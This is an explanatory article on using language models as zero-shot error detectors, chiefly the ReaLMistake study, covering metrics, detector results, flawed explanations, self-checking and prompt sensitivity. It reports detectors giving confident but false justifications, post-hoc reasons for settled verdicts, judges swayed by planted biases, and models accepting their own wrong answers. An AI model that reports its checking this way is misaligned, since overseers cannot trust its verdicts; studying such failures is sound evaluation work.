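# Zero-shot error detection by language models, compared with expert annotators

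## What a zero-shot error detector does

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text, and some of what it writes is wrong. A zero-shot error detector is a language model used to catch such mistakes. It receives a task and a response to that task, usually from another model, and is asked whether the response contains an error. "Zero-shot" means that the detector works from instructions alone, with no worked examples and no training for this particular job. It returns a verdict, "error" or "no error", often with an explanation. To evaluate a detector, researchers ask qualified people to label the same responses, then score its verdicts against those labels.

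Zero-shot error detectors are attractive mostly because they save expert time. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das et al., 2024), experts spent about six minutes on each response, and those responses required only high-school mathematics and facts from Wikipedia. Harder material takes far longer to annotate. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025), labeling 200 competition-level mathematics solutions step by step took over 500 hours of human work, or about two and a half hours per solution.

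### One case from task to verdict

Kamoi and colleagues built a test set called ReaLMistake from responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, and printed several cases in full. In one, the model must assume that the date is 18 January 2018, reason before answering, and call the question unanswerable if it includes incorrect information. The question is in which era the Norwegian composer who gave his name to the Grieg crater on Mars was composing.

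GPT-4's response identifies Edvard Grieg, with his dates (1843 to 1907), and gives the Romantic era as its answer. These facts about Grieg are correct, but the crater is on Mercury, so the question has a false premise and the correct answer was "unanswerable". The expert annotator labelled the response an error.

The detector's prompt first defines an error as a response that fails to follow any of the instructions or requirements in the task. The task and the response come next, each enclosed by marker lines. The prompt then asks for an explanation, followed by one of two fixed closing sentences, which state either that the response "contains an error" or that it "contains no error". Because a model writes its reply from beginning to end, an explanation that comes first can affect the verdict. The researchers search the reply for the fixed phrases to find the verdict, and count a reply with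 neither phrase as invalid.

On the Grieg case, detectors based on a later version of GPT-4 and on Claude 3 Opus returned "no error", and both explanations repeated the claim that the crater is on Mars. A detector based on the weaker model Mixtral 8x7B returned "error", which matches the expert's verdict and so gets full credit when only verdicts are scored. But the reason it gave was that the response had not restated the assumed date, which the task did not require.

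### Four kinds of error

The Grieg response contains a false statement about the world. Kamoi and colleagues classify such errors under "parameterized knowledge", meaning facts that a model has to recall from its training because the prompt does not supply them. The detector, too, has only what it learned in training, whereas the annotators could look facts up.

A careful reader can find mistakes of reasoning without outside knowledge. In another ReaLMistake task, the model had to write a mathematics problem about Marla, who completes 32 laps of a track per hour. Llama 2 made her a cyclist on a track 800 metres in diameter and computed her speed as 0.8 kilometres per hour, as if she covered one diameter in an hour.

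GPT-4's attempt at the same task has correct arithmetic but still counts as an error, because it ignores the instructions to write a problem about relative speed and a solution that rounds to the nearest whole number. A detector that checks only the arithmetic will miss these failures.

The remaining kind of error is unfaithfulness to a supplied text. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary of the article says the regulator rejected it. A claim can be unfaithful to the text and still be true. In one ReaLMistake case, GPT-4 cited a news story as proof that the rugby player Mick Adams was born in Widnes, when the relevant line mentions only that he captained the Widnes club. He may well have been born there, but the story does not establish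 it.

The boundaries between these kinds of error are not sharp. The annotator of the Adams case filed it under reasoning and failure to follow instructions, although the project's guidelines class a misreading of the evidence as unfaithfulness. Definitions also vary between papers. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy of "hallucinations" (roughly, unsupported or fabricated content), puts failure to follow instructions, conflict with the supplied text and self-contradiction all under faithfulness. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) counts a wrong answer expressed with uncertainty as an error but not a hallucination. Figures for hallucination detection and error detection may therefore cover different sets of mistakes.

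Which kind of error is most common also depends on the test. *GRACE* (2026) examined mistakes on four question sets. On the two sets of logic questions, at least 98% of the errors were failures of reasoning, while on the two that require combining facts from several passages, at least 97% were mishandled evidence. A single language model did the initial fault-finding, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the difference is so large that the conclusion probably holds.

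### What the task is not

Much research on language models as judges has them choose the better of two responses. This is useful for comparing models, but the chosen response may still be wrong. The choice is also fairly easy to sway. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features that bias a judge model in a response's favor without improving the response. The judge's choice between two responses flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% when it scored each response separately.

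A single score can be hard to interpret because it combines several qualities. A typical scoring prompt, printed in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), asks for one number from 0 to 100 that covers helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. A 70 might mean a correct response with poor layout or a polished one with a false date. Someone also has to choose a cut-off to turn a score into a verdict, and the same is true of human grades. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) counted a proof as correct only if it had earned 7 points out of 7. When 6-point proofs also counted as correct, the measured accuracy of most models changed, even though their output was the same.

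Locating an error asks for more than detecting one. In the test set that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, assembled, the model must give the number of the earliest wrong step in a mathematical solution, or −1 if every step is right. The restriction to the earliest step has a good reason: once a solution has x = 2 where it should have x = 3, later steps may follow valid rules from a wrong value, and people can argue about whether those steps are "wrong". Pandit and colleagues scored the same models on both jobs. GPT-5 reached 89.7% on deciding whether a whole solution was sound and 70.6% on naming the first faulty step. (Both figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on correct and on incorrect items.)

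Correcting an error is a separate skill from finding it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that models of that year were poor at finding the first mistake in a chain of reasoning but often repaired it once told where it was. A model can also find a mistake and fail to repair it. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that picked out the faulty step in a problem about handshakes but then changed the answer to 22, when the true answer was 12. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that if a verdict triggers another attempt, researchers should count how many wrong answers the attempt repairs and how many right ones it damages. That seems right for systems that retry automatically, but this count matters less where a person takes over.

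Finally, a detector has no known solution to compare with. Having one makes the task much easier. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cites a loss of 5 to 18 percentage points of accuracy when a judge model is not given the reference answer. Comparing final answers also misses errors in the steps leading to them. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues' experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest set of problems.

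Those figures come from 2024 models, but *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for much newer ones. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers credited as correct came from guessing, numerical search or another shortcut instead of a derivation. Whether a shortcut is an error depends on what the task required. In one example, the task was to find six consecutive primes with a given product, and the model found them by testing numbers near the product's sixth root. The paper counts this as a failure to show the intended reasoning. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so any six primes with the right product must be the correct answer, and a detector that checks the response against the stated task would have little reason to flag it.

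### What a verdict is for

A yes-or-no verdict is crude, but a program can act on it directly by rejecting a flagged response, asking for a new one, or sending it to a person. Commercial products already work this way. Microsoft's tool for checking whether a text stays within its source has a fast mode that returns only "grounded" or "ungrounded" and a slower mode that includes an explanation. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* lets a customer choose whether to block a failed response and show a replacement message, or only record the detection.

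Some designs add a third option. The verifier prompt in *Trust but Verify* (2026) allows "accept", "reject" or "challenge", where a challenge sends one doubtful claim back for further justification. The prompt also states that the verifier is "not checking against a known answer", so it closely resembles the ReaLMistake detector.

### The four outcomes and the basic measures

A response either contains an error or does not, and the detector either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a detector checks 100 responses, 40 of which contain an error.

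| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response contains an error | 24 (hits) | 16 (misses) | 40 |
| Response is correct | 6 (false alarms) | 54 (correct passes) | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Recall is the share of erroneous responses that the detector flags, here 24/40 or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged responses that really contain an error, 24/30 or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct responses that the detector flags, 6/60 or 10%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, (24 + 54)/100 or 78%. F1 combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

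F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 / 1.4 ≈ 0.69

F1 leaves out the correct passes altogether, which turns out to favour detectors that flag nearly everything.

Precision and accuracy both depend on the base rate, the share of responses that contain an error. If the same detector, with 60% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, checks 100 responses of which only 10 contain errors, it produces 6 hits and 9 false alarms. Its precision falls from 80% to 40%, while its accuracy rises to 87%, still below the 90% that a detector would get by never flagging anything.

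In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a panel of models missed few errors but raised many false alarms when it checked 500 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture. The author had found errors in 190 of the translations. The panel flagged 287, including 185 of those 190, for a recall of 97.4% and a precision of 64.5%. It therefore also flagged about a third of the translations that the author considered valid. That false alarm rate may be acceptable for deciding what a human should reread, but it would be too high for blocking text automatically.

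Misses and false alarms can also cancel out in the overall rate. Ren and colleagues' automatic judge marked 32.4% of solutions as shortcuts, close to the experts' 35.2%, but it found only 61% of the solutions that the experts had marked. Such a judge is decent for estimating how common the problem is but unreliable for classifying individual solutions.

Papers differ in how they name these measures. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation checkers, uses "detection rate" for recall and "FPR" for the false alarm rate. Zheng and colleagues use "F1" for the harmonic mean of the success rates on erroneous and on correct solutions, which Pandit and colleagues call "balanced F1". For the detector in the table, those rates are 60% and 90%, so their harmonic mean is 0.72, compared with a standard F1 of 0.69. The difference can be much larger at other base rates.

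### Why open-ended tasks make poor tests

All of these measures score a detector against labels that are assumed to be correct. That assumption is reasonable for arithmetic errors but often not for summaries, because people cannot objectively decide whether a summary includes the important content of its source, as Kamoi and colleagues point out. Their study therefore used tasks with checkable requirements, and it dropped responses that annotators marked "not sure".

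In *Halluscoring 2026*, two annotators checked responses against verified answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance level, 1 for perfect), was between 0.94 and 0.98. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of annotators marked the errors in summaries. Scoring one group against the other gave an F1 of only 0.28 to 0.34, even when any overlap between marked passages counted as a match. The contrast is striking, although the studies used different measures and marking a passage is harder than labelling a whole response.

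*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) attributes many conflicts between annotators, models and adjudicators to different ideas of what a hallucination is. When annotators and models disagreed, the adjudicators mostly sided with the models, so some apparent false alarms were probably errors that the annotators had missed. A clearer definition would help resolve these conflicts, but not disagreements over sentences that can be read two ways, so *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) had professional linguists mark ambiguous summary sentences as a separate category.

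Forcing a single label onto such items distorts comparisons among detectors and between detectors and people. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested five models as judges of toxic language, where several ratings can be reasonable. The usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for more than one acceptable rating. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that pooling the labels of raters who disagree often makes model judges appear to match or surpass humans. With a matched human baseline, people outperformed the models overall on all three of its benchmarks.

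## The ReaLMistake experiment

To build a test with labels that people could agree on, Kamoi and colleagues needed natural mistakes and clear grounds for calling them mistakes. In early 2024 it was hard to get both. GPT-4 rarely failed at grade-school mathematics any more, while questions that required specialist knowledge or very long documents would have been too hard for the annotators. Some earlier datasets avoid the problem by asking a model to make mistakes on purpose, but these may not resemble natural ones. The researchers instead took fairly ordinary material and made it trickier by adding many small requirements or a single false detail.

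The resulting test set has 900 responses, 420 from GPT-4-0613 (the June 2023 version of GPT-4) and 480 from Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The responses and the detectors' verdicts on them date from February and March 2024.

### The tasks and their labels

In the maths task, a model must write a word problem and its solution according to a list of requirements. The researchers took problems from an existing collection, extracted their properties (mostly with GPT-4), and used two to four properties of each as requirements for a new problem. A requirement might specify a concept, a phrase that has to appear, or the types of number allowed. Every question must also have a unique answer and no superfluous information, and its solution must not use approximations. GPT-4 failed to follow an instruction in 57% of its responses and reasoned wrongly in 25%; some responses had both kinds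 of error.

In the claim-checking task, the model receives a sentence from Wikipedia and passages from web pages cited to support it. It must check every piece of information in the sentence, give line numbers for the evidence, and conclude that the claim is supported, not supported or unclear. One unsupported detail makes the whole claim "not supported". A response that reaches the right conclusion but skips a detail still counts as an error.

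The answerability task consists of factual questions adapted from ones that Wikipedia can answer. For a third of the cases, the researchers had GPT-4 add a detail with a wrong number, and for another third, a detail with some other factual mistake. For the rest, they set an imaginary date early enough that the question might depend on later events. The model should call a question unanswerable if it contains a mistake or needs knowledge from after the given date. The Grieg crater question comes from this task.

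Fourteen faculty members and graduate students labelled the responses after about two weeks of training. One person labelled each response and another checked the label. The annotators had nine pages of instructions with examples, whereas the detectors got a single paragraph. Kamoi and colleagues argue that detectors need no further guidance because the tasks state their requirements. This is mostly right, but a few finer points appear only in the annotators' instructions, such as how many of a question's mistakes a response has to point out. These points probably explain little of the gap between detectors and experts, because the detectors missed so many plain errors.

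Experts found errors in about 62% of GPT-4's responses and 80% of Llama 2's, with almost no variation between tasks. Most users of a good model would encounter much lower error rates, so the detectors' precision is higher here than it would be in ordinary use.

### How the 12 detectors did

The 12 detectors ranged from small open models to the best commercial models of the time. They received the same instructions for every task, with no hint about what kind of error to expect. The table gives their recall and precision, in percent, on GPT-4's responses. Each figure is an average over four prompts that differed in wording and label order, both of which affected recall in most models. The detectors are in order of their rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' replies. "GPT-4-0125" is the January 2024 version.

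| Detector | Arena rating | Maths: recall / precision | Claim-checking: recall / precision | Answerability: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125 | 1251 | 59.5 / 88.9 | 11.9 / 95.0 | 12.6 / 88.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1247 | 35.9 / 94.9 | 38.6 / 78.2 | 26.4 / 74.9 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 1159 | 48.0 / 94.4 | 6.8 / 100.0 | 11.5 / 79.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 1146 | 23.3 / 82.9 | 17.0 / 67.1 | 8.9 / 55.4 |
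| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 1118 | 41.7 / 78.1 | 39.2 / 67.2 | 31.6 / 78.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1114 | 35.1 / 75.5 | 44.3 / 61.3 | 29.6 / 60.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1096 | 64.1 / 77.3 | 36.9 / 49.9 | 19.3 / 72.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1082 | 75.3 / 73.0 | 83.2 / 62.4 | 79.3 / 65.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1043 | 52.3 / 62.6 | 73.0 / 62.0 | 81.3 / 62.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 1032 | 49.7 / 77.4 | 60.8 / 59.8 | 54.0 / 68.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 1029 | 50.0 / 61.6 | 60.5 / 62.3 | 57.2 / 64.0 |
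| Mistral 7B | 1004 | 4.3 / 22.8 | 45.2 / 58.4 | 45.4 / 59.8 |
| Experts | – | 81.8 / 100.0 | 95.5 / 95.5 | 86.4 / 95.0 |

The strongest models were poor at detecting errors. In the claim-checking task, 88 of GPT-4's 140 responses contained an error, and GPT-4-0125 found about 10 of them on average. In the answerability task, it found 11 of 87. The responses it flagged nearly always contained an error. Claude 3 Opus found about 34 of the 88 in claim-checking, but it also flagged roughly a fifth of the correct responses.

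The experts' F1 on these responses, measured on a sample of 35 per task, was 90.0 for maths, 95.5 for claim-checking and 90.5 for answerability. The best detector on each task scored 70.9, 69.9 and 69.8, respectively. These scores overstate how well the detectors did. Well over half of the responses contain an error, so a detector that always answered "error" would have an F1 of about 77, which no detector reached on any of the three tasks.

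Kamoi and colleagues also compared the detectors with a lower baseline, a random guesser that answers "error" as often as errors occur. Its F1 equals the base rate. The detectors beat it in only 11 of 72 comparisons across the three tasks and both sources of responses.

GPT-4-0125 came closest to the experts in the study when detecting errors in Llama 2's maths problems, with an F1 of 90.8 against their 98.3. On Llama 2's responses to the other tasks, it scored 68.5 for claim-checking and 75.9 for answerability, where the experts made no errors in their sample.

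The researchers also tried taking several verdicts and going with the majority, and adding written evaluation steps to the prompt, without consistent improvement.

### Stronger models were more precise but missed more

In the table, precision tends to fall from top to bottom, while recall tends to rise in claim-checking and answerability. Kamoi and colleagues measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 if two orderings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. On GPT-4's responses, the correlation between a detector's Arena rating and its precision was 0.90 for maths, 0.78 for claim-checking and 0.58 for answerability. The rating's correlation with recall was −0.77 for claim-checking and −0.75 for answerability. Correlations with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were similar.

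High recall alone does not show that the weaker models could detect errors. In claim-checking, Llama 2 70B flagged 83% of the erroneous responses, but its accuracy of 58.2% implies that it also flagged about 84% of the correct ones. Its verdicts therefore contained almost no information about which responses had errors. GPT-4-0125 flagged 12% of the erroneous responses and only about 1% of the correct ones, so its verdicts were somewhat informative, but it flagged far too few responses. In their poster for the study, Kamoi and colleagues call strong models "conservative about detecting mistakes", which describes the pattern well but does not explain it.

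Two of the three highest-rated detectors were versions of GPT-4 checking GPT-4's responses, but the pattern does not depend on them. Without them, the correlation between rating and recall, recalculated from the published figures, is still about −0.66 for claim-checking and −0.67 for answerability. These numbers are rough because they are based on only ten models, several of which are closely related and therefore not independent observations.

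The maths task is an exception. On GPT-4's maths problems, recall was essentially unrelated to the Arena rating (−0.03), and on Llama 2's it rose with the rating (0.48, though this could be chance with 12 models). One possible reason is that a detector can compare a maths response directly with a list of explicit requirements and redo its sums, whereas the answerability task requires knowledge of the relevant fact. This cannot be the whole explanation, because claim-checking also supplies everything the detector needs, and GPT-4-0613 had its lowest recall on that task.

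The negative correlation was also weaker on Llama 2's responses, at −0.53 for claim-checking and −0.22 for answerability, neither clearly different from zero. The finding concerns 12 models from early 2024 and is clearest for errors made by GPT-4, so it is not evidence that detectors generally miss more errors as models improve.

### Marla's 32 laps

One response shows how a detector can be wrong, or be right but deserve little credit. The task was to write a maths problem that requires an understanding of relative speed on a circular track and includes the phrase "Marla completes 32 laps around the track per hour". The solution had to involve division and rounding to the nearest whole number, and include whole numbers, fractions, numbers with one decimal place and numbers with two.

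GPT-4 made the track 400 metres long and asked how many kilometres Marla runs in 2.5 hours. The solution multiplies 32 by 400 to get 12,800 metres per hour, converts this to 12.8 kilometres per hour, and multiplies by 2.5 to get 32 kilometres. All of this is correct, but the expert labelled the response an error because the problem does not involve relative speed, nothing gets rounded, and no number has two decimal places.

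(The requirements are slightly at odds with each other, since one of the general rules forbids approximation and rounding is arguably a form of it. But this does not rescue the response, which has only one runner and therefore no relative speed.)

GPT-4-0125 returned "error", and its explanation correctly identified the missing rounding. The explanation did not mention relative speed, and it began with the claim that the response broke the rule about types of number but then concluded that 2.5 was an allowed type. Kamoi and colleagues classed this as a correct verdict with insufficient reasoning, which seems fair.

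Claude 3 Opus returned "no error". It went through the requirements one at a time and found each one met. It described the problem as one about relative speed and counted the final answer of 32 kilometres as an example of rounding, although 12.8 × 2.5 is exactly 32. The explanation reads like a careful check and might well convince a reader who did not repeat it.

Llama 2 70B returned "error", but the mistake it described does not exist. Its explanation was that 12.8 kilometres per hour times 2.5 hours is 3,200 metres, so Marla runs 3.2 kilometres, not 32. The verdict still earns full credit because it matches the expert's label. The paper's commentary correctly describes the reasoning as wrong, but also lists the verdict as wrong, apparently by oversight.

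The other two detectors in the example, Qwen 1.5 72B and Mixtral 8x7B, returned "no error". Qwen's explanation referred to numbers with two decimal places in the solution, though the solution has none, and Mixtral's explanation treated the final answer as rounded.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

The main results don't show how many hits were like Llama 2's verdict on the Marla problem. Kamoi and colleagues examined explanations from five detectors by hand: GPT-4-0125, Claude 3 Opus and three open models that had done relatively well. They took each detector's explanations for 20 of GPT-4's responses per task, 300 explanations in all, and sorted them by whether the verdict was right and whether the reasoning was correct, insufficient, wrong or absent.

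GPT-4-0125 and Claude 3 Opus gave relatively good explanations, though both made mistakes, especially in the maths task. The open models gave considerably worse ones. Their reasoning was often wrong even when the verdict was right, and they often reported errors in correct responses, which helps to explain their low precision.

The paper prints all five detectors' explanations for one GPT-4 response from each of the three tasks. All three responses contain an error. Eight of the 15 verdicts correctly said "error", but none of the 15 explanations was fully right. GPT-4-0125's explanation of the Marla problem came closest. The three cases are illustrations, not a random sample, so the proportions are weak evidence of how the detectors perform overall, but the cases show that a detector can reach the correct verdict without a fully correct explanation.

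In the most instructive of the three examples, GPT-4 checked the claim that the rugby player Mick Adams was born in Widnes and died aged 65 in Tamworth, Australia. It wrongly found support for the birthplace, found none for the place of death, and concluded that it was unclear whether the claim was supported. Under the task's rules, it should have answered "not supported". The expert objected to that conclusion, to the false support for the birthplace, and to the failure to check Adams's age at death.

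Four of the five detectors returned "error", and all five accepted that the evidence placed Adams's birth in Widnes. GPT-4-0125, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 had some basis for their verdicts, since they identified that the conclusion should have been "not supported". Mixtral objected to the "unclear" conclusion because the evidence did not contradict the claim, which might therefore be true, but that is no reason to reject "unclear". GPT-4-0125's explanation also contradicted itself, first faulting the response for finding no information about the place of death and then confirming that the evidence contains none.

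Although the prompt asked for the verdict last, Llama 2 opened with "error" in all three printed examples and then gave reasons, so the written explanation could not have informed the opening verdict. One of its reasons on the Grieg question was that the question asks about a future event in the past tense, but the event is the work of a composer who died in 1907. Llama 2 seems to have generated reasons to support a verdict that was already settled, which is consistent with its flagging correct responses about as often as erroneous ones in claim-checking.

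A correct verdict with a wrong explanation may do no harm if someone uses only the verdict, perhaps to trigger a second attempt. The explanation matters more when a person or another model has to act on it. Anyone who followed Llama 2's explanation of the Marla problem would replace a correct distance with a false one and leave the actual errors in place. Because recall also counts correct verdicts with wrong explanations, the recall figures are upper limits on how often the detectors found the errors the experts identified.

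### Did GPT-4 have trouble with its own errors?

In every task, both versions of GPT-4 had lower recall on GPT-4's responses than on Llama 2's. Only GPT-4-0613 was checking its own responses, but GPT-4-0125 is a later version of the same model and may well share many of its weaknesses. The table compares them with Claude 3 Opus, which wrote none of the responses. Each cell gives recall in percent, first on GPT-4's responses and then on Llama 2's.

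| Detector | Maths: GPT-4's / Llama 2's | Claim-checking: GPT-4's / Llama 2's | Answerability: GPT-4's / Llama 2's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 | 48.0 / 81.2 | 6.8 / 25.8 | 11.5 / 45.2 |
| GPT-4-0125 | 59.5 / 86.9 | 11.9 / 54.8 | 12.6 / 62.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35.9 / 72.7 | 38.6 / 32.6 | 26.4 / 13.3 |

For maths, the simplest explanation is that GPT-4's errors were harder to find. Claude 3 Opus also found GPT-4's errors only half as often as Llama 2's, and the test included none of Claude's own errors. Llama 2 reasoned wrongly in 51% of its maths responses, twice GPT-4's rate, and some of the results were absurd. In Llama 2's attempt at the Marla problem, she cycles 32 laps an hour at 0.8 kilometres per hour. GPT-4's version is fluent and correctly calculated, and its faults are omissions.

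Later research has found the same difference with other models. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested detectors on responses from models of varying strength and found that stronger models' errors were harder to detect across three domains. Its explanation is that a strong model that misses a case early on tends to build a consistent argument on the mistake, while a weak model visibly contradicts itself. When the study used a separate model to look for such surface errors, it found fewer of them in stronger models' responses.

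This explanation fails in the other two tasks. Claude 3 Opus found a larger share of GPT-4's errors than of Llama 2's in both. In the answerability task, so did nine of the ten detectors that were not versions of GPT-4. GPT-4's errors in that task were evidently harder for GPT-4 but not for detectors in general. GPT-4-0125 found 13% of them and 62% of Llama 2's.

Part of this could be a greater readiness to flag anything written by Llama 2. In claim-checking, GPT-4-0125 seems to have done just that: its recall and accuracy imply that it flagged about 17% of Llama 2's correct responses, compared with about 1% of GPT-4's. But in the answerability task the same calculation gives about 5% and 3%, so there the difference in recall must come mostly from the erroneous responses themselves. (Llama 2 produced only about 30 correct responses per task, so these false alarm rates are imprecise.)

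The two models also made different kinds of errors. For example, Llama 2 correctly called the Grieg question unanswerable, but argued that Grieg could not have been composing in 1973, when the crater supposedly received its name. The expert labelled this an error of reasoning. A detector can reject that argument without knowing which planet the crater is on, whereas a detector that shared the false belief in GPT-4's response would miss the error. Across the answerability task, Kamoi and colleagues found faulty reasoning in 48% of Llama 2's responses and 22% of GPT-4's. This difference would explain GPT-4's results if Claude 3 Opus had also been good at catching Llama 2's faulty reasoning, but its recall on those responses was only 13%, and it is not clear why.

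A simple lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the missed errors either. GPT-4-0613 had itself inserted many of the false details, after being instructed to start from correct information and then change it. It could presumably recall some of the true facts at that point, yet it often missed the false ones when answering the questions, and again when checking the answers. Recognising a false statement inside an otherwise normal question may be harder for a model than recalling the fact when asked for it.

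The dataset gives a reasonable hint that GPT-4 was worse at finding its own errors in the two tasks about facts and evidence, but no good evidence of this in maths. The results are not conclusive because the dataset has responses from only two models, and any difference between those models can look like a special weakness of the detector.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) has a better design for this purpose, but it covers only questions about medical images. Six models each checked their own and one another's wrong answers. The analysis adjusted for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how readily each model's wrong answers are accepted. After both adjustments, all six models still accepted their own wrong answers more often than the others'. The paper mentions shared blind spots and answer style as possible reasons.

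Results for mathematical reasoning are more mixed. When Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check one another's solutions step by step, GPT-5 and Gemini both had the most trouble finding Gemini's errors. All three models found errors most easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. In mathematics, the difficulty of the errors seems to matter a great deal, and some models, but not others, may also have particular trouble finding their own errors.

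### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published results on ReaLMistake for models from 2025 or 2026. This is a little surprising, because the dataset, the prompts and the original detectors' outputs are all public, and running all four prompts takes only 3,600 verdicts per model. The low recall that made the study well known comes from models that are now several generations old, so it doesn't show how much newer models have improved on the same responses.

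Repeating the experiment with newer models would be useful, but a high score would need careful interpretation. The labels have been online since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on some of them. The responses also come from GPT-4-0613 and Llama 2 70B, whose mistakes are probably easier to spot than those of current models, if it is still true that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect.

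## How prompt wording and label order change the verdict

The ReaLMistake recall figures are averages over four prompts, and recall varied widely between prompts. In claim-checking, Mixtral 8x7B found 44% of the errors in GPT-4's responses on average. With one of the four prompts, it found 28 of 31 errors (90%) in a sample of 50 responses. A researcher using only that prompt would have reported about twice the average recall.

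### Two wordings and two label orders

Kamoi and colleagues combined two wordings with two label orders to make four prompts. One wording asks the detector to "detect errors" in the response and allows the verdicts "contains an error" and "contains no error". The other asks the detector to evaluate whether the response is valid and allows the verdicts "is not valid" and "is valid". Each wording has a type A and a type B version, which list the two verdicts in opposite orders. The researchers intended all four prompts to apply the same definition of an error.

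On average over the 12 detectors and three tasks, recall was 16.9 percentage points higher with the "detect errors" wording (standard deviation 20.3). Reversing the label order changed recall by an average of 16.0 points with that wording (standard deviation 21.7) and 27.2 points with the "valid" wording (standard deviation 23.9). The standard deviations describe how much the effects varied between detectors and tasks, and are not margins of error for the averages. Two of the three are larger than the average effect, so some detectors must have changed far more than average and others very little, or in the opposite direction.

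The three averages are enough to work out how far each prompt's recall lay from the mean of all four, in percentage points:

| Wording | Order with higher recall | Order with lower recall |
|---|---|---|
| "Detect errors" | +16 | 0 |
| "Evaluate whether the response is valid" | +5 | −22 |

The highest and lowest results differ by about 38 points, which is a very large gap for prompts that are meant to be equivalent.

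The wording effect is hard to explain because the two wordings differ in several ways at once. They describe the task differently, use different words for the verdicts, and define the standard differently, one by what makes a response valid and the other by what counts as an error. A request to detect errors may suggest that there are errors to find. "Not valid" may also be a harsher verdict than "contains an error", so that a detector gives it only to worse responses. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

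A literal reading of the "detect errors" prompt does not explain the difference in recall. The prompt says to flag a response that "does not follow any of the instructions", which could literally mean a response that follows none of them. A detector that read it this way would flag almost nothing, but this prompt had the higher recall.

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were less affected by the prompt than most other detectors. For GPT-4, this is partly because its recall in claim-checking and answerability was already too low to fall much further. Claude 3 Opus was not robust to larger changes. When Kamoi and colleagues added four evaluation steps to one of the prompts (read the task, read the response, check each requirement, choose a verdict), Claude's recall on GPT-4's responses rose by 19.5 points in maths and fell by 31.8 points in claim-checking. GPT-4-0125's recall changed by less than 5 points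 in every task. Qwen 1.5 14B changed most, with its recall on Llama 2's claim-checking responses falling by 70.5 points.

### Which label order raised recall?

The paper contradicts itself about which prompts list "error" first. Its main text says that the type B prompts do and that they had higher recall, which suggests that detectors tend to choose the first option. But the appendix prints the type A prompts in full, and they list "error" first, while type B reverses the order. If type B lists "no error" first and did have the higher recall, the same results show a tendency to choose the last option.

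A figure caption in the appendix is also contradictory. According to the caption, listing "no error" first increases recall, but a note in brackets adds that the detectors miss more errors. Higher recall means fewer missed errors, so one of these claims must be wrong. The same contradictions appear in Kamoi and colleagues' earlier version of the paper, and their poster has no results on label order.

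Kamoi and colleagues also reported three detectors' recall on 50 of GPT-4's responses per task, using a single prompt with the "detect errors" wording and "error" listed first. The table compares these figures with the averages over all four prompts, in percent.

| Detector | Maths: this prompt / average | Claim-checking: this prompt / average | Answerability: this prompt / average |
|---|---|---|---|
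| Mixtral 8x7B | 58.6 / 35.1 | 90.3 / 44.3 | 35.7 / 29.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96.6 / 64.1 | 61.3 / 36.9 | 42.9 / 19.3 |
| GPT-4-0125 | 65.5 / 59.5 | 12.9 / 11.9 | 14.3 / 12.6 |

Recall with this prompt was about 18 points above the average. If listing "error" first raises recall, the expected difference is about 16 points, because the prompt's wording and label order both increase recall. If listing "error" first lowers recall, the two effects nearly cancel and the expected difference is about zero.

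Mixtral's claim-checking result is particularly hard to reconcile with the second possibility. Its recall averages 44.3% across the four prompts, so the four figures add up to about 177. If recall had been at least as high with "no error" listed first, the two "detect errors" prompts alone would add up to more than 180. The same argument applies to GPT-3.5 Turbo in the answerability task.

The samples are small, and the 50 responses could have been unusually easy, but that seems unlikely to explain much, because GPT-4-0125's recall on them was only 1 to 6 points above its average. Most likely, then, listing "error" first raised recall, and the main text has the right conclusion but the wrong letter. This evidence covers only three of the 12 detectors, so the question remains unsettled. Calculating recall separately for each prompt from the detectors' published outputs would answer it.

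### Rewording compared with repetition

A detector may also change its verdict when it receives the same prompt again. Models often generate text partly at random, and repeated runs can differ even with that randomness turned off. If an experiment tests each of two wordings only once, some of this noise will look like an effect of wording.

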